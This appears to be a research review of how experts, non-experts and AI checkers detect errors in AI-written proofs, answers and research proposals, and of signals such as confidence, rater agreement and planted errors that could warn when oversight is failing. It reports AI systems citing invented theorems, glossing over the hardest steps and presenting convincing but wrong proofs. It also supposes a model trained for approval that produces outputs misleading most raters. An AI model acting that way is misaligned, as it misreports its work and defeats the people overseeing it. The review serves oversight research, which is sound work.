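*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) introduced five collections of correct and flawed reasoning and measured how well experts and models checked them. The table shows the experts' results. The last column gives the share of flawed items for which the expert's account of the error matched the reference.

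| Material | Errors flagged | Correct work flagged | Error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| Surgery | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Law | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| Lojban | 87% | 1% | 87% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 92% | 7% | 60% |

Legal experts flagged 82% of the flawed sentences but gave the same reason as the reference for only 59%. Some of the gap probably reflects experts describing the same fault differently, but a verdict alone can still overstate how much a checker has understood, as it did with the students who rejected a flawed proof for the wrong reasons.

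The rows do not form a scale of difficulty because the tasks differed in other ways. The medical questions were mostly ones that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and clinicians judged whole answers to them. For surgery, law and Lojban, experts judged one sentence at a time. Recchia and colleagues also left out the 16–20% of sentences in those three subjects that only one reviewer had criticised. Some of these were probably matters of opinion, but others may have been errors subtle enough for a second expert to miss. Leaving them out makes experts look better at detecting errors than they are.

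Partway through the medical task, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 had answered only 20% of the whole question set correctly. One clinician, who worked on all of it, then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians' answers hardly changed. The later questions may have been easier, but the first clinician's results suggest that some misses came from trusting the model too much.

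Almost all the models did better than an individual clinician on the medical questions, but all of them fell well below the experts on Lojban, probably because there is so little Lojban text to train on. The models' ranking also changed with the subject. OpenAI's o3-mini was among the best at explaining errors in medicine and programming but did poorly in law, where Anthropic's Claude models did best. The models are from early 2025, so their exact standing against experts is out of date. But the changes in ranking are a problem for any account that predicts oversight from one general rating, as the double ReLU does. They also suggest that a detection curve from one field may not apply to another.

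### Do the results transfer to people?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, which covered little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but it did not improve when a single consultant argued for one answer.

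Among the models, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. These models were weaker than the debaters but, unlike the people, already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Two of five then improved by 7 to 10 points, and the other three barely changed. A researcher using one model to predict how people would respond could therefore have predicted a gain, a loss or little change, depending on the model. The human result is also uncertain, because the percentages imply about 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

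People and models may also respond to difficulty in opposite ways. *Variation in Verification* found that models rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, because they trusted their own wrong solutions. The non-experts who checked answers at graded levels of difficulty in 2024 recognised hard questions but did not reject more of the answers. If people tend to accept hard answers that models would reject, a model's detection curve will poorly predict how many errors people miss on hard tasks, which is where the shape of the human curve is disputed.

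Models don't get tired or run out of time as people do, so an experiment with models may not show a collapse caused by a time limit. But models can be inconsistent. When Naik and colleagues had each model check every proof three times with the same instructions, the smaller models were up to 25 percentage points less likely than the leading ones to give the same verdict each time. Researchers can average out this inconsistency with repeated checks, as Engels and colleagues did in the code game by taking the majority of five. This is harder with people, because a person who checks the same proof again will remember the first attempt.

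Models also learn from much of the same text as the models they check, so they may share blind spots that people lack. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. Of the 14 models in the oversight games, 11 came from Google or Meta, so about a third of the possible pairings were between models from the same developer. Using a more capable checker may not remove the shared blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge made errors in the same places, even when the researchers switched to more capable versions. Human raters might catch some of these shared errors, in which case the models' detection rates would underestimate how many errors people detect.

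People have larger gaps in their knowledge than language models, which are trained on text about almost every field. Detection that depends on one fact could therefore collapse in a person but decline gradually in a model. Testing this would require having people and models check the same outputs and comparing their results item by item to see whether both start to fail on the same ones.

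## Mathematics and research judgement in practice

Mathematicians and AI safety researchers already have to judge AI work that is near or beyond their own level. Mathematicians are in the better position, because a wrong proof contains a step that fails, and a computer can sometimes check every step. Nobody has an equivalent test for a research proposal. A proposal may take months to carry out, and people can still disagree afterwards about whether it was worth doing.

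### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

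Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but the withdrawals don't show how many contain errors. Checkers found all the flawed manuscripts in a day if there were only three, but just 5% of them if there were 60. The quick discovery of a sign error is also weak evidence about how soon anyone would find a fault in an argument's structure, because a sign error is a local slip, like the misused letters that students noticed in proofs.

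About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's post *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can verify each step. That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts for human readers. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, estimates that certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. At two weeks each, the 400 manuscripts would need about 800 weeks of specialist work.

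### Refereeing First Proof

First Proof tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. Its first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proofs Second Batch of Math Problems Test AI* describes some of the solutions as "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 specialists to referee 39 solutions to ten problems, written by four AI systems. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it, mostly during a two-day meeting in June. The editors then combined the reports on each solution into one decision.

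| Decision | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

Solutions in the top two rows passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor or major, the editors told them to call it minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

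The referees seem to have agreed well. The editors' summaries describe a debate about whether one failed solution deserved rejection or major revisions, but no disagreement about whether a solution should pass. Conditions were favourable, though, because the referees were in the same place and could ask each other mathematical questions. Some also compared the AI solutions with the problem author's own, which someone checking a solution to an open problem cannot do.

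Many of the errors were in the parts hardest to check. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI systems tended to handle routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the most difficult ones. In some solutions, the systems claimed that a key step followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result. In one, the system relied on a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. That paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved.

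Another solution, to a problem about random processes, used a published result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical term that allows exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. Like the backdoor hidden in random numbers, the error depends on one fact, but here a careful reader can look up the reference.

By convention, mathematicians also expect an author to convince the referee, so a referee who can't follow a step should reject it. If referees keep to this rule, work beyond their competence will lead to false alarms rather than misses. The solution that caused the debate relied on a claim that appears nowhere in the literature. The referees spent a long time on it and thought it was probably true, but they still failed the solution because it did not prove the claim. By contrast, non-experts who checked AI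 answers in the experiments described earlier tended to approve what they could not follow.

First Proof did not measure how often its referees detected errors. It used their verdicts as the standard for correctness, so a solution with an error that every referee missed would count as flawless. One referee wrote that the technical arguments in a solution that passed were "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

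### How closely graders agree

In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians wrote 77 research-level problems and graded AI systems' proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). The models almost never reported being stuck, and instead presented convincing but incorrect proofs. In a small reliability check, different mathematicians graded the same answers. Their scores matched exactly in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point in 89.6%.

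The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two graders choosing scores at random on a four-point scale would come within one point 62.5% of the time and match exactly 25% of the time. One point also separates a complete proof from one that has made only "major progress", so two graders can be within a point of each other and still disagree about whether the proof is finished, which is the question that matters most for error detection.

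The graders' agreement looks weaker than the First Proof referees', but the graders had to make a finer judgement. A grader who thinks a proof has a gap must also decide how much progress the proof represents, and graders can disagree about that even when they have found the same error.

### What a proof checker does and doesn't do

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that proofs in languages such as Lean are easy to check because every step has exactly one meaning and the proof is divided into parts that a program can check separately. Length is therefore much less of a problem for the program than for a human reader, who may lose track of the argument in a long proof.

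Faults that referees found in First Proof solutions illustrate what Lean would and would not catch if someone translated those solutions faithfully.

| Fault | Would Lean expose it? |
|---|---|
| The cited theorem does not exist | Yes, because it needs a proof or appears as an unproved assumption |
| A result that holds "almost everywhere" is used as if it held everywhere | Yes |
| "Standard arguments" replace the hardest step | Yes |
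| The solution proves a weaker theorem than the one asked for | No |
| The solution uses an invented definition of the central concept | No |

In the last two rows, the proof may be valid but prove the wrong thing, so a person has to compare the formal statement with what the mathematician meant. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* acknowledges that, in its own test of 68 problems, a solution that passes Lean's checks is reliable only if the problem was translated correctly into Lean. Fifty of the translations came from an existing Google project, and AI produced the other 18. Epoch AI warns that errors may remain because its staff are not Lean experts.

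Such errors can be easy to overlook. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it defines 2 − 3 as 0. Someone who forgets this can prove the false claim that a − b is never negative. A statement can also include an assumption that nothing satisfies, and Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion.

Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, but its difficulty varies too. One First Proof problem concerned a weighted sum of coin flips, and a good student could probably compare it with a formal version. Another asked about the "relative Dressian" of a matroid, which takes several layers of definitions to describe. Someone who doesn't know the field has little chance of noticing a slightly wrong definition. With Lean, raters therefore need to understand the statement rather than follow the proof, and their error detection could still decline gradually or collapse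 when the statement exceeds their competence.

Some mathematical questions have no obvious formal version. One First Proof problem was to find a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a description of what they count. Three systems found different answers that passed, and the referees called some of them unnatural or contrived. Lean could check that each answer gives the right numbers, but not whether it is a good interpretation.

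Translation has also been laborious. Barkallah and colleagues wrote that formalising research mathematics can take months or years of expert effort, even with substantial help from AI. OpenAI's release suggests that the effort required is falling quickly. As a less laborious alternative, Barkallah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite ordinary proofs as self-contained parts in plain language, then check each part. This caught more errors in research papers than asking the model to check the whole text. But an AI model still makes the judgements, so this method lacks the certainty of Lean.

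### Auditing papers that people have already checked

AI can also find errors that human checking has missed. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes how he and colleagues audited papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post work without refereeing. They asked the model GPT-6.1 Sol to find each paper's main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples. After a verification step, they sorted the papers by how serious the findings were.

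| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August to September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor error: a simple repair is enough | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Edge case: the meaning is clear but the wording leaves a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |

About one in 17 of the earlier papers had a serious error that its authors and any colleagues who read the draft had missed. The true share could well be higher, because the search relied on counterexamples and would have missed a broken proof of a true theorem.

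Gehrunger offers two explanations for the drop in August and September. Authors may have started running AI checks before posting, in which case the papers improved. Or more of the arguments may come from AI and contain errors that are harder for a model to detect, in which case detection declined. The audit would have produced the same figures if 10% of papers in both periods had major errors and the model's detection rate fell from 60% to 15%. Gehrunger thinks the first explanation is likely, and it fits what colleagues tell him. The later figure for major errors is very uncertain because it represents only two papers.

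Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. He could confirm a concrete counterexample in minutes. An AI checker can therefore extend the range of errors a person can catch, because the person only has to confirm the error, not find it. This doesn't help with errors the AI misses, and Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many there were. Such audits are not limited to mathematics. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers.

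### Errors that nobody has counted

Evidence from real checking can show that a type of error gets past experts, and sometimes how long it goes unnoticed. A paper Castillo-Ramirez co-authored, published in 2023, contained a faulty proof that his co-author noticed about three years later. Such evidence cannot provide a detection rate, because nobody has counted the undiscovered errors. Even known errors are hard to count because, as Castillo-Ramirez points out, journals rarely publish corrections and many mistakes are known only to experts in the field.

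The same gap affects tests built from real errors. Barkallah and colleagues collected 109 errors from 100 papers whose authors had later corrected them. They counted every other flag from their system as a false alarm, but they note that this overstates the number of false alarms because some flags may point to real errors the authors never disclosed.

Two independent teams could narrow the gap by checking the same manuscripts. Suppose one team finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, which suggests that it detects about 67% of errors and that there are 30 in total. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. But if the manuscripts contain another 30 errors that neither team could recognise, the real total is 60 and the first team's detection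 rate is 33%. The method can't count errors beyond both teams' competence, and those errors determine the far end of the detection curve.

Field evidence can't distinguish a gradual decline in error detection from a collapse, because if people report fewer errors in harder work, either the work contains fewer errors or the checkers are missing more of them.

### Judging research proposals

Choosing which research to do is a harder test, because there may be no error to find. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

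The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Preferences included | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
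| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% | 19 |

At first, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, but it seems to have made strong confidence a better predictor of which preferences others would share. The low agreement doesn't prove that the researchers were poor judges, because even good judges should split roughly evenly between two proposals of similar quality.

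The final test kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and saw a gap of at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with that researcher on 77% of them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, and the others did no better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. On 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

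The 77% is the agreement on pairs chosen for their clear difference in quality, so it doesn't measure researchers' accuracy on proposals in general. That selection removed the close calls, which are probably the hardest to judge. The researchers also had about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, and a reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

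Baig and colleagues also analysed recordings of the discussions. They attributed 32% of the disagreements to misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, all of which more time or information could fix. They attributed another 44% to different expectations about what would work or views of what makes a proposal valuable. More careful reading would not settle these disagreements, which are more like the mathematicians' dispute over how much a proof can leave out than like missed errors.

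### Why agreement is a weaker standard than truth

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

If two experts are equally accurate, make independent errors and agree 77% of the time, then each picks the better proposal either 87% or 13% of the time. Both accuracies produce the same agreement rate, so agreement alone can't be used to detect judgement that has fallen below chance. An accuracy of 13% would require the experts to share a preference for something that worse proposals tend to have.

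Even in the better case, scoring a model by its agreement with experts penalises good judgement. If each expert is right 87% of the time, a model that always picked the better proposal would match only 87% of their labels. A model that scores below chance may have poor judgement, or it may have detected something the experts overlooked. Baig and colleagues found evidence of poor judgement in the models they tested, which gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. They found this by reading the models' reasoning, because the scores alone could not distinguish the two explanations.

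A better standard is to carry out the research and judge the results. Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, had six AI models propose 415 small experiments based on recent papers on language technology. Each model ranked its proposals, and other AI systems then attempted all of them. Three AI auditors judged which results were most valuable. The models' first choices matched the auditors' more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they did better than picking the experiment each model had written down first.

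Kanke also cites a study by Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones. The AI ideas lost their advantage when researchers carried the ideas out. The experts' early ratings were therefore a poor guide to the finished research, however well the experts agreed.

Results don't remove the need for judgement, however. In Kanke's study, four experiments tested the same idea, and reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three counted as successes because they required a difference of only five percentage points, while the fourth required eight and counted as a failure. Value is even harder to define. *TastyBench* measured it by how quickly other researchers cite a paper, which its developers suspect is a flawed measure.

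### Where the outside check stops

An outside check such as Lean changes the error detection rate only for the work it covers. In the invented example below, unaided raters catch fewer errors as difficulty increases, while a proof checker and a person who reads the formal statement together catch 98%. The last two rows differ only in how much of the work comes with a formal proof.

| Share of errors caught | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
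|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No formal proofs | 90% | 75% | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Formal proofs for everything up to level 3, then none | 98% | 98% | 98% | 45% | 30% |
| Formal proofs for 90%, 70%, 45%, 20% and 5% of the work | 97% | 91% | 77% | 56% | 33% |

In the middle row, detection collapses between levels 3 and 4, where the formal proofs run out, although the raters' own ability declines gradually. The proofs could run out this abruptly if Lean's library lacked a field's basic definitions, because nobody could then translate anything that depended on them. If coverage declines gradually, so does detection. An outside check can therefore turn a gradual decline into a collapse or prevent a collapse, depending on where its coverage ends.

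Mathematicians can see this boundary because each manuscript either comes with a checked proof or doesn't. They could also measure how well referees detect errors by having them read the ordinary versions of some arguments before anyone formalises them. Comparing the referees' judgements with Lean's results would give a detection rate at several levels of difficulty. AI safety researchers could do something similar with experiments that take a day to run, but not with proposals whose value depends on how future AI systems behave. For those proposals, it is unknown whether error detection declines gradually or collapses, and more ratings from the same experts would not reveal which.

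## Whether failing oversight gives early warning

Developers often learn whether a rater was right only much later, if at all, but they can watch for indirect signs that oversight is failing. Raters may become less confident, disagree more, or miss errors that the developer has planted. These signs give early warning only if they appear before the ratings become useless, which depends on whether error detection declines gradually, collapses or falls below chance.

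### Confidence

Raters' confidence would be a good warning if it fell as fast as their accuracy. Psychologists have tested this with two-choice questions, where people pick an answer and then give the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it is right. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described what is now called the hard–easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and slightly underconfident on easy ones.

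Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, summarise 16 experiments of this kind. Average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Confidence fell along with accuracy, but less than half as far. On two nearly impossible tasks, judging whether European or Asian children had drawn certain sketches and whether share prices would go up or down, people's more confident answers were no more likely to be right.

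Researchers can exaggerate the effect if they sort questions by how many participants got them right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, avoided this by setting the difficulty in advance. For example, they asked which of two cities had more people, and counted the question as harder when the populations were closer. For every 10-point drop in accuracy from easy to hard questions, untrained people's confidence fell by an average of 3.7 points. The figure was 3.0 for people trained to judge probabilities and 6.0 for experts who knew about the effect.

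The table below applies the figure for the untrained group to two of the hypothetical declines from the first section. It assumes that confidence equals accuracy when people are right 78% of the time, which is roughly where confidence and accuracy matched for that group.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline: accuracy | 95% | 85% | 73% | 61% | 51% |
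| Gradual decline: confidence | 84% | 81% | 76% | 72% | 68% |
| Cliff: accuracy | 95% | 94% | 92% | 54% | 50% |
| Cliff: confidence | 84% | 84% | 83% | 69% | 68% |

Confidence drops by three to five points per level when accuracy declines gradually, which gives a weak but real warning, but it barely changes before a sudden collapse in accuracy. The warning may be even weaker when people check AI outputs, because programmers in the experiments described earlier were usually confident about code whose defects they had missed.

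Finding out whether an individual's confidence is reliable also takes a lot of data. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated someone who gives a probability of 80% to things that are true 70% of the time, and 20% to things that are true 35% of the time. On a test of 100 questions, this person could look perfectly calibrated up to half the time.

### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

Confidence would be a much worse guide if the least competent raters were the most confident. Justin Kruger and David Dunning seemed to find something like this in 1999. People in the bottom quarter on a test of logical reasoning scored around the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to do a task as to recognise their mistakes in it. If so, raters who take on work beyond their competence would also lose the ability to notice it.

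Critics reply that the pattern is largely a statistical artefact. If everyone gives roughly the same estimate of their own ability, the weakest people will overestimate themselves the most, even if everyone has equal insight. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10. When asked about individual questions, however, the weakest participants were considerably less certain than the strongest.

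McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, asked 151 students and graduates to rate their confidence after each of 90 two-choice puzzles. Weaker participants were less confident overall. Everyone was about equally unsure of their wrong answers, but stronger participants were much more confident in their right ones. Weaker participants' confidence was therefore a poorer guide to which of their answers were right.

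*A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, comes closer to the original view. It reports two studies, one on grammar and one on logical reasoning, with about 4,000 people each. A model in which low scorers are worse at telling whether they are correct fitted the results better than one in which everyone is equally good at it. The critics replied in *The Psychologist* that this difference explained only a small part of the classic pattern, at the extremes of ability. One of the effect's original authors had argued in the same magazine that other ways of testing for a lack of insight avoid the statistical problem.

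The dispute is mainly about why weak performers overestimate their total scores. Both sides have evidence that weak performers are also worse at telling which of their answers are wrong, which matters more for monitoring raters. A developer should therefore ask raters how confident they are in each verdict, not how good they think they are at the job. Average confidence should fall as the work exceeds their competence, but a second reviewer who checks only the least confident verdicts will catch a shrinking share of the errors.

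AI assistance may make overall self-ratings even less useful. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports a study in which people who used a language model on law school admission questions scored about 3 points higher than a comparison group but still overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers usually overestimate the most, but in this study that pattern shrank or disappeared. A developer could not have used those self-ratings to find the people who most needed help.

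### When most people are confidently wrong

People's confidence can indicate how likely they are to be right, even when their accuracy is close to chance. *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which people matched words from unfamiliar languages to their English meanings. They were right 58.1% of the time overall, 54% when they thought they were guessing wildly, and 66% when they felt fairly sure.

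Koriat then tested what happens when most people pick the wrong answer. Forty-one students answered 105 two-choice general knowledge questions, some chosen because they were likely to mislead. On 35 questions, at least 28 of the 41 students picked the right answer, and on 13, at least 28 picked the wrong one. Neither answer had a clear majority on the other 57.

| | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
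| No clear majority | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| Most students wrong | 22.9% | 69.2% |

Students were more confident on the misleading questions than on those where they were nearly guessing. On the misleading questions, they were also more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The pattern was much the same for more and less knowledgeable students. Koriat (2011) found that confidence was also higher for the majority's choice in perceptual comparisons, and Koriat and Adiv (2015) reviewed similar results from several domains.

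In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, Koriat (2012) suggests that people bring several considerations to mind and feel confident when most of them favour the same answer. These considerations come from a largely shared pool, so whatever misleads one person tends to mislead others and make them all confident in the wrong answer.

If raters' accuracy fell below chance in this way, their confidence would drop until they were nearly guessing and then rise slightly. A developer could easily mistake the rise for a recovery. Sending the least confident verdicts to a second reviewer would also backfire, because it would select correct verdicts more often than wrong ones. The evidence comes from only 13 misleading questions, but a model trained to win approval could produce many outputs that mislead most raters.

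### Agreement between raters

Developers can track disagreement without an answer key, provided that two people rate the same output. The formula used earlier for experts choosing between research proposals, which assumes equally accurate raters and independent errors, gives these rates of agreement for the three invented declines:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
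| Gradual decline: accuracy | 95% | 85% | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Gradual decline: agreement | 91% | 75% | 61% | 52% | 50% |
| Cliff: accuracy | 95% | 94% | 92% | 54% | 50% |
| Cliff: agreement | 91% | 89% | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Decline below chance: accuracy | 95% | 82% | 64% | 45% | 31% |
| Decline below chance: agreement | 91% | 70% | 54% | 51% | 57% |

Agreement is a better warning of a gradual decline than confidence is. When accuracy first falls by 10 points, agreement falls by 16. Before a sudden collapse, agreement falls by only six points over two levels, which a developer could easily attribute to noise. When accuracy declines below chance, agreement reaches its lowest point near 50% and then rises as raters increasingly agree on wrong answers.

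Agreement between raters may not fall at all if the work mixes straightforward and misleading items. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time on straightforward items and 20% of the time on misleading ones. Two raters will agree 68% of the time on either kind. If the share of misleading items rose from zero to 100%, accuracy would fall from 80% to 20% while agreement stayed at 68%. The students' answers fit this reasoning. At their average accuracies, two students would agree about 65% of the time on the misleading questions and about 50% of the time on questions with no clear majority.

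Raters who judge one output at a time can also agree because they approve almost everything. Two neutral raters with a d′ of 2 flag 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of correct ones, so they agree 73% of the time. Two deferential raters who each flag 16% of outputs at random also agree 73% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater flags outputs. If half the outputs are wrong, kappa is 0.46 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

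Kappa does not correct for shared mistakes, and neither does combining agreement with confidence, because agreement and confidence can both rise when the same thing misleads the raters. Comparing quick verdicts with those of specialists who have far more time, or training in a different field, is more likely to expose a shared mistake.

### Planted errors

Planted errors measure detection directly, unlike confidence and agreement. Airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. The system records whether the screener reports each one, then reveals that the threat was artificial. Harlan Mills proposed a similar method for software, called error seeding, in the early 1970s. A team plants known bugs in a program, and testers search for bugs without knowing which ones are planted.

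Error seeding also gives an estimate of how many natural errors there are. Suppose raters catch 30 of 50 planted errors and find 12 natural ones. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, they have found about 60% of the natural errors, so there are about 12 / 0.6 = 20 in total and about eight remain. Even under that assumption the estimate is rough, because catching 30 of 50 is consistent with a true detection rate from 46% to 72%, which would put the total between 17 and 26.

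The estimate is much too low if planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. If raters catch 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the natural ones, the 12 natural errors they found come from a total of 40, so 28 remain instead of the estimated eight.

Training for approval can make this worse. Suppose a new version of the model also makes 20 errors, but they are so convincing that raters find only one. Raters still catch 60% of the old planted errors, so the developer estimates that the model made fewer than two errors and concludes that it has improved enormously. Planted errors therefore give no warning of below-chance judgement unless they resemble the errors the current model makes. A developer could make them more alike by planting real errors that specialists have found in the current model's output and mixing them into the raters' ordinary work. Finding those errors is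 slow and expensive.

A test with planted errors can measure how far a rater corrects each error, as well as whether they catch it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately inaccurate score, labelled as coming from a person or an AI system. Some scores were too harsh and others too lenient, and the researchers based their measure on the expert's final mark. This kind of test can show whether an expert's corrections get smaller before the expert stops objecting altogether.

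### Rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images, similar to X-rays of luggage, for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The students who classified blood cells in the voting experiment described earlier showed the same effect.

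This makes planted errors harder to use, because adding them makes errors more common and may keep raters more alert. If 1% of outputs in ordinary work are wrong and the developer raises that to 10% in a test, raters will probably do better in the test than in their usual work.

The low-prevalence effect could also reduce detection as models improve and errors become rarer, even if the errors get no harder to find. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues traced much of the effect to a change in people's criterion rather than their sensitivity. If false alarms fall along with detection, the raters may only need more frequent practice, with feedback, on outputs that contain errors.

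### How many planted errors it takes

To notice a decline, a developer has to plant enough errors to distinguish it from chance. Suppose the developer compares the detection rates in two periods, p₁ and p₂, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The approximate number of planted errors needed in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

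A test for a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 70% needs about 290 planted errors per period, and a test for a fall from 80% to 50% needs about 36. If planted errors make up only 1% of the raters' work, so that raters don't become unusually alert, those tests require about 29,000 and 3,600 outputs per period. Tracking ten raters separately requires ten times as many.

A gradual decline can go unnoticed for months. Suppose a developer plants 100 errors a month for raters to find, and the detection rate starts at 80% and falls by two points a month. Comparing the first month with the latest would probably reveal the decline only after about ten months of data. Fitting a line through all the months would reveal it after about eight, when the detection rate would be 66%. The raters would still be catching most errors, so the developer would have time to respond.

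If detection instead dropped from 80% to 50% in a single month, 100 planted errors would almost certainly reveal it that month. A sudden drop is therefore easier to detect than a gradual one once it has happened. But the earlier months would have given no warning, and the developer might already have trained a model on the bad ratings.

### Errors that people can see

A model's mistakes on easy tasks could also serve as a warning, because raters who see them might become more suspicious of its harder work, which they are less able to check.

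In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them $0.50 for each success.

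The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Participants who saw errors on easy diagrams bid an average of $0.23, compared with $0.25 for those who saw errors on hard ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). In a survey, errors on easy tasks lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, errors on easy tasks also lowered bids more among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, but only after five errors.

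The bids also changed little with the number of errors. Someone who cares only about the expected payment should bid half a dollar times the tool's chance of success. By that rule, the average bids imply a success rate of 54% after one error in ten and 42% after five. The implied rate fell by only 12 points, while the tool's success rate in the demonstration fell by 40. People may have bid less because they dislike risk or effort, so these percentages are only a rough guide to their beliefs. Still, the response is about as weak as the change in confidence on hard quiz questions.

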